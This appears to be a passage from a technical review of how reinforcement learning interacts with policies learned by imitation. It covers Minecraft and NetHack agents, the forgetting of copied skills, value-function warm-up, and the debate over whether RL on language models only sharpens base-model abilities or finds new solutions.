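Several of the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested also reached the iron pickaxe from scratch. In OpenAI's version of the game, an agent with random weights couldn't reliably collect a log, even though it received rewards for items along the way. The easier controls and rules in Hafner and colleagues' version therefore probably account for most of the progress up to the iron pickaxe. Only DreamerV3 found diamonds, so its algorithm accounts for the last step.

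| Agent | Human recordings | Reward | Help from the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | Winning, plus following human strategies | Few simplifications |
| Video PreTraining | About 70,000 hours of video | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | None; ordinary mouse and keyboard |
| OpenAI Five | Only for varying item purchases | Winning, plus many intermediate rewards | Fewer heroes, hand-written rules |
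| DreamerV3 | None | Items on the way to a diamond | Simple crafting, easier block breaking |

In both StarCraft and Minecraft, agents that started from random weights failed when they used the game's ordinary controls and had no hand-written rules, and human data made progress possible. The broader claim that hard games require human demonstrations is too strong. The most informative comparison would be to run DreamerV3's algorithm from scratch in OpenAI's version of Minecraft, but no experiment has done this yet.

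### Practising in a model of the game

Dreamer 4, a newer agent, combines the two approaches. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings of paid players, with the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It first learned a world model from the recordings, then cloned the players' actions, and finally did reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the clone. The agent didn't play the real game until the researchers tested it. Training this way is useful for robots, because practicing in the real world with a half-trained policy can be dangerous.

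The researchers ran each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table gives the share in which it obtained each item.

| Item | Clone without a world model | Clone built on the world model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped most with the later items. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes in the episodes where the agent succeeded. The diamond figure represents only seven episodes, so it is a rough estimate.

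The larger jump for the iron pickaxe, from 0.6% to 16.9%, came earlier, when the clone was built on a network that had first learned to predict the game. The same human recordings can thus teach an agent both how the game world works and what people do in it, and here learning to predict the game made cloning far more effective. Hafner and colleagues didn't try starting the imagined reinforcement learning from a random policy, so their results don't show how much the cloning stage contributed.

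Dreamer 4 also shows that an agent does worse when it never practises in the real game. OpenAI's earlier agent found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, though its episodes were much shorter than Dreamer 4's. It had 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in Minecraft itself, and it also trained on far more human video than Dreamer 4.

Some recent agents meant to play many games rely on cloning alone. *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning requires someone to extract a reward from each game, so researchers typically apply it to one game at a time. The agent in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) doesn't need new human recordings either. It learns from scripted experts that play automatically generated games, and does no reinforcement learning in the game it will finally play. But *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that policies trained on many games often lose precision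 and become unreliable over long tasks. Reinforcement learning also improved Dreamer 4 most on long tasks.

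## Whether copied skills survive reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can erase what a clone learned by imitation. In StarCraft and Minecraft, agents did much worse without a KL penalty that kept them close to human play. Baker and colleagues suspected that their Minecraft agent had forgotten later skills while it practised earlier ones. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in several environments and found that an agent often loses a skill before reaching the part of the task that requires it.

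### How a skill disappears before the agent needs it

Suppose an agent trained to imitate human kart driving handles the last part of a track well but often crashes on the first few bends. At the start of reinforcement learning, almost all its experience comes from those bends. Each update changes weights that the network also uses farther along the track, and the agent has too little experience from there to correct the damage. By the time it gets past the first bends reliably, it may no longer be able to drive the rest.

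In a toy example by Wołczyk and colleagues, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. Each step in the correct direction earns 1 and each wrong step earns −1. The agent sees only a number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. It steps right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The agent has already learned to step left on the way back.

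Suppose $c=0.1$ and gradient training from zero weights has taught the agent to step left 98% of the time on the way back. Nearly all of this skill is stored in $b$, which is about −3.85, while $w$ is only about −0.39. Learning to step right on the way out then also changes mostly $b$. Once the agent steps right 98% of the time on the way out, it also steps right about 97% of the time on the way back. With $c=1$, the changes to $w$ and $b$ cancel out on the way back, and the agent keeps its skill. The damage therefore depends on how similar the network's inputs are in the two situations. In the experiments, forgetting also got worse as the researchers moved the apple farther away, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip.

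Wołczyk and colleagues describe two ways an agent can end up in this position. In a *state coverage gap*, the starting policy is good in distant states but was never trained on the nearby ones. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is decent everywhere, but its small errors compound, so it rarely reaches the distant states. Cloned policies usually have the second kind of gap.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, so an agent can't memorise them. Wołczyk and colleagues started from an existing clone trained on 115 billion steps recorded from AutoAscend, a hand-written program, rather than from human players. The clone scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend went much deeper. They then trained the clone with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for increases in the game's score.

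| Training | Average score | Average depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, before reinforcement learning | 5,218 | |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Clone, then plain reinforcement learning | 647 | 1.02 |
| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| The same, with replay of the demonstrator's states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| The same, with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

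Under plain reinforcement learning, the clone lost nearly nine tenths of its score and ended up slightly worse than an agent trained without demonstrations. Kickstarting, which adds a KL penalty for diverging from the clone in the states the agent visits, doubled the clone's score. However, a bonus for varied actions was turned off in the runs with retention methods such as kickstarting. That bonus pushes a policy toward randomness, so it may account for part of the collapse under plain reinforcement learning.

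The researchers also loaded saved games from deeper in the dungeon to see which skills remained. One level they tested was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate points but unlocks equipment that matters later. The agent trained with plain reinforcement learning lost the ability to solve it. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving this ability, because the agent didn't reach Sokoban early in training and the penalty didn't cover it. Replaying AutoAscend's games kept the agent practicing the skill throughout training, although kickstarting still gave the higher overall score.

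### Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

The other two main experiments concern state coverage gaps and start from policies learned through earlier reinforcement learning, not imitation. They test whether a skill survives, regardless of how it was learned.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers first trained an agent only from the seventh room onward, then made it play from the beginning. Its success rate in the seventh room fell while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its original level. When training included replay of old states, the success rate stayed close to its original level, and the agent learned faster and scored higher overall.

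In the robot task, a simulated arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy had mastered the last two stages but had never seen the first two. Training it further with plain reinforcement learning did no better than training from scratch. Its success rate at the last stage had fallen to zero by 100,000 steps, even though the network still gave high probability to some of the right actions there. With replay of old states, the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time, which requires about 95% success at each stage.

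Variations on this task support the explanation. When the familiar stages came first, the agent kept practising them, and plain reinforcement learning did as well as the retention methods. When Wołczyk and colleagues put one unfamiliar stage before them, the starting policy still gave a small head start over training from scratch, but with four unfamiliar stages it gave none. A larger network didn't reliably help.

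### Bad advice from an untrained value estimate

Uchendu and Xiao found that an agent can also lose a copied skill if its value function is still random when reinforcement learning begins. A clone has learned only which actions to take, so it has no value function, and designers often have to start with a random one.

If the clone correctly steers 10 degrees into a bend but the random value function rates 40 degrees higher, an algorithm that moves the policy toward the highest-rated action will train it to steer into the barrier. Algorithms that compare each result with the value estimate have a related problem. If the estimate is too high, even a good result falls below it, and training makes the actions that led to that result less likely.

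Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, showed this happening and proposed a warm-up in which the frozen policy acts, with occasional random actions, while only the value function learns. They then train both. The agent failed completely on the harder tasks without this warm-up. On three simulated manipulation tasks, agents that started from cloned policies still got worse at first even with the warm-up, but they recovered and reached the best possible success rates.

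Designers could instead learn the value function from the recordings, but Xiao and colleagues found that such functions kept underrating unfamiliar actions even after 500,000 steps of new experience. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also discarded the old value function and trained a new one on the recordings for 0.5% of the total training steps, which matched or beat keeping the old one. They got better results when they let the new value function adjust the policy during this warm-up, so researchers don't agree on whether the policy should stay frozen.

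Warm-up doesn't always work. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found 5,000 warm-up steps crucial, but in *Policy Decorator* (2024) warm-up made training unstable, and three of six runs still broke down after an attempted fix. Warm-up also doesn't protect skills in states the agent hasn't reached yet. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the NetHack agent's value estimate for 500 million steps before letting the policy change, but plain reinforcement learning still ruined the policy.

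### Which protection works when

Replay and kickstarting add almost the same penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the agent. They differ in where the states $s$ come from. Replay uses stored states from the demonstrations or the earlier training, so it protects skills that the agent can't yet reach. It requires old data, though sometimes very little: in the robot task, 100 stored examples were enough for good performance.

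Kickstarting penalizes the agent for departing from the starting policy in the states it currently visits. The method needs no stored data and suits a clone that is roughly right everywhere, as in NetHack. But it failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. In the robot task, the starting policy had never learned to use a hammer, so the penalty pushed the agent to copy that policy's useless movements in front of the nail.

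Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, originally used the method to train a new agent from an older one. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, a large network learned with a smaller one as its teacher. The penalty's weight changed automatically during training and was almost zero after two billion steps. The student's final score was 56.9 against the teacher's 39.7, on a scale where human performance is 100, so the fading penalty didn't hold the agent at its teacher's level, as in Minecraft.

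*Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to the weights themselves:

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is a weight's starting value and $F_i$ measures how strongly the starting policy's choices depend on it. It needs neither old data nor much extra computing, and it beat plain reinforcement learning in NetHack and the robot task, but the best alternative always beat it. For large robot models, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related option, which is to train only a small set of added weights.

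Wołczyk and colleagues warn that any of these penalties can stop the agent from improving when the starting policy is poor. Xiao and colleagues found that an added cloning loss removed the early drop in performance but could lower the final result. Reward is also an unreliable way to tell which skills are worth keeping, as Sokoban shows.

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by never changing the clone. A separate policy starts from random weights. At each step, it and the frozen clone each propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimated value:

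$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_{\text{clone}},\,a_{\text{RL}}\}} Q(s,a).$$

The value function $Q$ is also trained on the assumption that the agent will choose this way in the future. Early on, the clone can lead the agent to rewards that the new policy wouldn't find. Later, the agent chooses the new policy's proposals more often, without the designers having to decide when to weaken a penalty. The agent can get stuck if $Q$ rates a good action too low for the agent to ever try it. The researchers address this with a variant that sometimes picks the lower-rated proposal.

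They tested this on real robots with human demonstrations. One robot had to hang a cloth on a hook, with 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps of practice. The clone succeeded in 65% of attempts, the new method in 85%, and the best rival reinforcement learning method in 35%. Each figure is based on 20 attempts, so the new method beat the clone by only four successes, which could be luck. The evidence is stronger for a block-lifting task in which the block was at the edge of the camera's view. The clone never succeeded there, while the new method succeeded 95% of the time. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to cooperating agents that learn from one human demonstrator.

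### Why language models seem to forget less

Researchers working on language models usually study a different question: whether training on a new task harms performance on unrelated ones. They also compare reinforcement learning with further supervised training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while supervised training reduced them substantially.

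Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives one 30% of the time, the other 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. If training keeps only the correct answers in their existing proportions, their shares become 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible change, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$, that makes the model always right. In this example, the change is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx 0.92$. Training the model to match demonstrations that always use the rarer answer would give the same accuracy with a larger change, $\ln(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$.

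They checked this on a small image-recognition task where they could calculate the least disruptive set of correct labels. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate test on science questions, training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong ones. So the benefit comes from the data, and supervised training can get it too. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a similar point with a simple mathematical model, in which correct demonstrations still cause forgetting because training also fits their style.

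The NetHack agent also learned from its own attempts, yet it lost nearly all its copied skills. One likely reason for the difference is that the language models could already solve part of their new tasks, so they only needed to change a little. They also received each whole problem in the prompt, whereas a game agent's early mistakes determine which situations it practises. The proof doesn't cover a long game, because it assumes a single choice with a right-or-wrong reward and training that converges.

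Language models can also forget skills during reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that handle both images and text and trained them on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. The table gives average accuracies for a model with 4 billion weights.

| Method | Right after training on each task | After all five tasks | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
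| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, but still a lot. On a set of other benchmarks, the model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with supervised training. The KL penalty reduced forgetting, but across three model sizes it didn't consistently improve final accuracy. Luo and colleagues point out that the penalty covers only prompts from the current task, while the forgetting happens on earlier tasks. Kickstarting has the same weakness in Sokoban. Luo and colleagues' own method discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it needs no old data.

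Theory can overstate how well reinforcement learning preserves old skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model with one old and one new behaviour. Supervised training on only new examples eventually eliminates the old behaviour, while mixing in 10% old examples preserves it at 10%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs the old behaviour, but the analysis assumes a training target that already includes it.

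Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation also depends on models forgetting more as their KL divergence from the original model grows, but one experiment found the opposite. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-weight model on science questions by supervised training, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had moved further from the original in KL divergence than the supervised one, yet it retained more of its earlier abilities. It still used about 68% of the attention heads (a type of network component) that the original model relied on for such questions, compared with 52% after supervised training alone. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may restore some of what supervised training disrupted, though they tested only one model on one task.

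## Whether the starting policy limits what reinforcement learning can find

An agent that starts from imitation mostly tries what its demonstrators did, so it may never acquire a new skill, even if it keeps every skill it copied. For this reason, some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only *sharpens* the starting policy, meaning that it makes the policy's existing good behaviour more frequent. Others think it also finds behaviour that the starting policy practically never showed.

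In Go, AlphaGo Master started from imitation of human games and still far surpassed human players. The recent dispute is mostly about language models trained on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The starting policy is usually a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, though it sometimes gets supervised fine-tuning first. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

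### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

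They also followed a model with 7 billion weights through training on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

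On new problems, most of the gain in success with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, while most of the loss in success with 256 attempts came later. In a separate test on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

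Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning is available without further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who sampled from a sharpened version of a base model's distribution and came close to GRPO on a standard mathematics test. The 2026 paper's subtitle describes what reinforcement learning adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Yue and colleagues think the starting policy makes the search possible but also limits it. Most answers that stray far from that policy are nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. They also found that a model of the same size, trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, beat the base model however many attempts each was given. So a network of that size could learn to solve more problems, but reinforcement learning hadn't taught it to.

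### How success on one attempt can cost success on many

Suppose algebra solves 80 problems out of 100 and geometry solves the other 20. A base model that tries algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40% solves 56% of the problems on its first attempt and 99.9% within ten. Reinforcement learning favours algebra because algebra works more often. If training raises algebra's share of attempts to 99%, first-attempt success rises to 79%, but success within ten attempts falls to 82%.

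In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that some such loss is unavoidable if the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem and each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. The base model must then overtake the trained one at large $k$ if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it and lose nothing. Success also doesn't fall on any problem if the model can learn a separate mix for each one and training follows the exact gradient. In the example, the model loses coverage because it doesn't learn which problems need geometry.

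Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but the proof applies only to a fixed list of strategies, all of which the base model already uses. It doesn't cover the disputed case, in which training produces a new strategy.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) shows that coverage is mainly at risk on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model usually fails but would solve with enough attempts. Sharpening does no harm on easy problems, and on problems far beyond the base model there is little coverage to lose.

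The training objective also contributes to the narrowing. Standard GRPO rewards each attempt separately, so ten correct answers by the same method earn as much as ten by different methods. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) instead train for the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. An attempt then earns credit only for improving on the best of the other $K-1$. With $K=8$, if the model solves a problem half the time, a correct answer is the only success in its group 0.8% of the time. If the model solves the problem 1% of the time, the figure is 93%, so training concentrates on the harder problem. On two models, their method raised pass@256 by 5.2% and 2.4% over an earlier method with the same aim, and it also outperformed GRPO.

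A KL penalty preserved varied strategies in StarCraft but didn't prevent the narrowing here. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell well below that of the model trained without it.

### Never sampled is not the same as impossible

Neural networks seldom assign an answer a probability of exactly zero, although systems that discard the least likely words when generating text can do so. An answer that never appears in 1,024 attempts could therefore have a probability of one in 10,000 or one in $10^{30}$. At one in 10,000, pass@1024 is only about 10%, so a test would usually record a failure. But a training run that made a million attempts at similar problems would succeed about 100 times and could reinforce each success. At one in $10^{30}$, the same run would find no correct answers to reinforce.

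The run in the table was smaller than that. Each batch had 128 problems with eight answers each, so 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers, or 230 for each of the 2,000 problems. The base model's pass@256 is therefore a fair guide to which problems the run could have solved by chance at the original success rates. To solve any others, the model first had to improve by training on different problems.

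Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, put a price on poor coverage. They compare the starting policy $\pi_0$ with the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty, and define

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a complete answer. Roughly, $C$ is the number of answers one must draw from the starting policy before a good one turns up. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from the model must draw on the order of $C$ of them, up to a cap that grows as the penalty weakens. The only way out is to check a sizeable fraction of all possible answers.

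The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among many bad ones. An algorithm can guess at weights that would make the good answer likely, which takes exponentially many tries as the number of weights grows, or it can keep sampling from the starting policy until the answer appears. It can need far fewer reward checks than tries if it checks only informative answers. Poor coverage therefore increases computing time even when the algorithm needs few reward checks.

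This theorem applies to a simplified model in which training adjusts something like the network's last layer. Foster and colleagues also show that, under a further assumption about the best policy, exploring word by word can make coverage of single steps matter instead of coverage of whole answers. In the 20-step task with ten actions per step, a random policy has $C=10^{20}$ for whole sequences but only 10 for each step. This reduction depends on restarting from a partial answer, much as Salimans and Chen restarted their agent partway through a recorded Atari game.

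Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a less demanding measure. For a reference policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of the reference's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer. A small value is good. They prove that a small value is both necessary and sufficient for a method that draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that this is less well understood.

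A model can have a low average loss, the usual measure of pretraining, and still have poor coverage of good answers. Suppose one model gives every good answer half the probability it should have, while another gives 98% of good answers the right probability but makes the other 2% a million times too rare. The second model has the lower loss, with a KL divergence of about 0.28 against 0.69. But it will almost never produce any of that 2%, even in 100 attempts, while the first model needs only about twice as many attempts to produce any good answer as a model with the right probabilities. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving.

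### From human chess games to chess puzzles

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a policy assigns to each legal move before and after training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* to examine how much the starting policy matters and how reinforcement learning changes it.

The researchers trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. The continuations came from a pretrained chess model, not a chess engine. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was right. They ran this last stage from checkpoints of four model sizes, for a total of 36 combinations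 of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Among puzzles of medium difficulty, the share that a model solved at the first attempt followed a simple law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}}-\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$L$ is the model's loss in predicting human games it hadn't seen, $N$ is its number of weights, $T$ is the amount of game data, and $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the computing used for reinforcement learning. $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of computing. Each tenfold increase in $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ adds $g$ to the score, so if $g$ were 0.05, ten times the computing would add five percentage points.

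Models that predicted human moves better solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and later performance had a magnitude of 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after ten thousand times as much. Models that had seen more games also improved faster, so weak starting policies didn't catch up. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the amount of data was 0.84. A better start also predicted a higher estimated plateau for the 20-million-weight model, the only size with enough data to make that estimate.

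These correlations are consistent with Chen and colleagues' warning about average loss. All the chess models learned from the same kind of game with the same method, so models with lower loss probably also had better coverage. This need not hold across different datasets. The law also describes only runs that are still improving. A check with a 1-billion-weight language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

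A better starting policy helped most when compute was limited. As the total compute budget for the 20-million-weight model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Under the fitted law, the best share rises more gently with model size, from about 20% at 50 million weights to 28% at 680 million. Extra pretraining eventually brings smaller returns, so more of the budget should go to reinforcement learning.

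The results above are for success on the first attempt. For the larger models, pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining could still raise it.

### Right and wrong moves that gained probability

Shen and colleagues then compared each model's move probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, on puzzles that it hadn't practised. They found three main changes:

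- The correct move was already among the model's three favourites and became more probable. This was the main change on easy puzzles.
- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three. This became more common on harder puzzles.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model already preferred became more probable. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

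Uniform sharpening can't explain the rise of rare moves. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and training has the effect of cubing and rescaling them, the last falls to 0.02%. Shen and colleagues tested whether raising the old probabilities to a single power would produce the new ones. The results fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot from position to position.

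However, a model that plays a move 4% of the time will find it in 48% of sets of 16 attempts. So what looks like the discovery of a single move can still count as sharpening under Yue and colleagues' test. The low probability matters more when a puzzle needs several such moves. If a solution has three moves at 4% each, the model completes it about once in 15,600 attempts.

Reinforcement learning made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose. The test puzzles weren't in the training set, so the model never earned a reward for these particular mistakes. Its extra confidence in them must have come from training on other positions, perhaps because moves of the same type had worked there. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' written analysis, mainly by leading them to consider more and better candidate moves. They still had trouble with lines of more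 than five moves.

### Solutions that the starting policy never found

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task that let them check every step against what the model had seen in pretraining. The model rewrites strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. In pretraining, it learned from random chains of these single steps, in both directions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter.

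The model could write only 256 tokens. Solving the string one rule at a time fit within that limit on the easiest problems, but each further level of difficulty added one step, and solutions to the harder problems exceeded it.

| Difficulty | Steps over the limit | Starting model, pass@64 | Starting model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
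| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, going straight from *bae* to *a* instead of first turning *bae* into *bc*. No such shortcut had appeared as a single step in pretraining, and the reward didn't require one. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

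Each difficulty level had only 16 test problems, but the starting model made 1,024 attempts at each problem and failed every time at levels 4 and 5, which is over 16,000 failures per level. Its average success rate at those levels was almost certainly below one in 5,000. Reinforcement learning found a shorter way to solve these problems, and the token limit makes that result look more dramatic because the starting model might have solved some of them with more room to write.

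The model could solve harder problems because it had easier ones to practise on. Its training set contained only levels 1 to 3. Suppose a shortcut occurs 1% of the time, and a hard problem needs four shortcuts. The starting model will solve it about once in 100 million attempts. An easier problem that needs only one shortcut earns a reward about once in 100 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the shortcut's frequency to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 66% of the time without having trained on it.

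Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by repeatedly cloning only its own correct attempts. This worked less well than GRPO, as the model improved faster at first but then stalled. A correct attempt can contain an invalid rewrite that happened to do no harm, and cloning reinforces that rewrite too. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages rewrites that occur more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

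The starting policy still mattered. When pretraining contained few chains of consecutive reductions, shortcuts never became established. Adding more reductions scattered among other steps didn't help much. Pretraining had to include consecutive reductions before the model could learn to merge them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used a valid shortcut. The model also applied one type of shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although no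 demonstration had contained it and no training problem had required it.

### Why the studies disagree

The base models that Yue and colleagues tested could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts. On one benchmark, pass@256 was 96.2% before training, so less than 4% of the problems were left for the model to learn to solve. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that their starting model almost never solved, made sure that it knew the individual steps, and trained it on a range of difficulties. They also continued training for thousands of rounds after the first shortcuts appeared. Both results can be right, because Abdulsalam and colleagues trained under conditions that favored finding new solutions, and Yue and colleagues had few unsolved problems on which to detect them.

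In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this explanation by controlling what small language models knew before reinforcement learning. The task combined two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 combined problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

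Two of the three models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from solving none of the test problems on the first attempt to solving 48%. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. A test score of zero can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't tell us whether the model will ever earn a reward on the training problems.

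A little imitation gave the other two models the starting ability they lacked. After supervised training on 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45%, and raised pass@64 from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, the model began at 75% and reached 99%, and most of the further gain was in first-attempt success, as the sharpening view predicts. The same algorithm appeared to sharpen existing abilities, discover new ones or do nothing, depending on the starting policy. Qu used very small models and an artificial task, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to larger models.

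### Limits of principle, of attempts and of training time

In principle, the starting policy strictly limits what reinforcement learning can find only if it gives an action exactly zero probability and nothing else in training changes that. The KL formula keeps such an action at zero forever, but it applies to a table of separate probabilities. In a neural network, an update on one problem changes the probabilities on others, so even an answer that the starting policy had almost no chance of producing can become likely enough to find.

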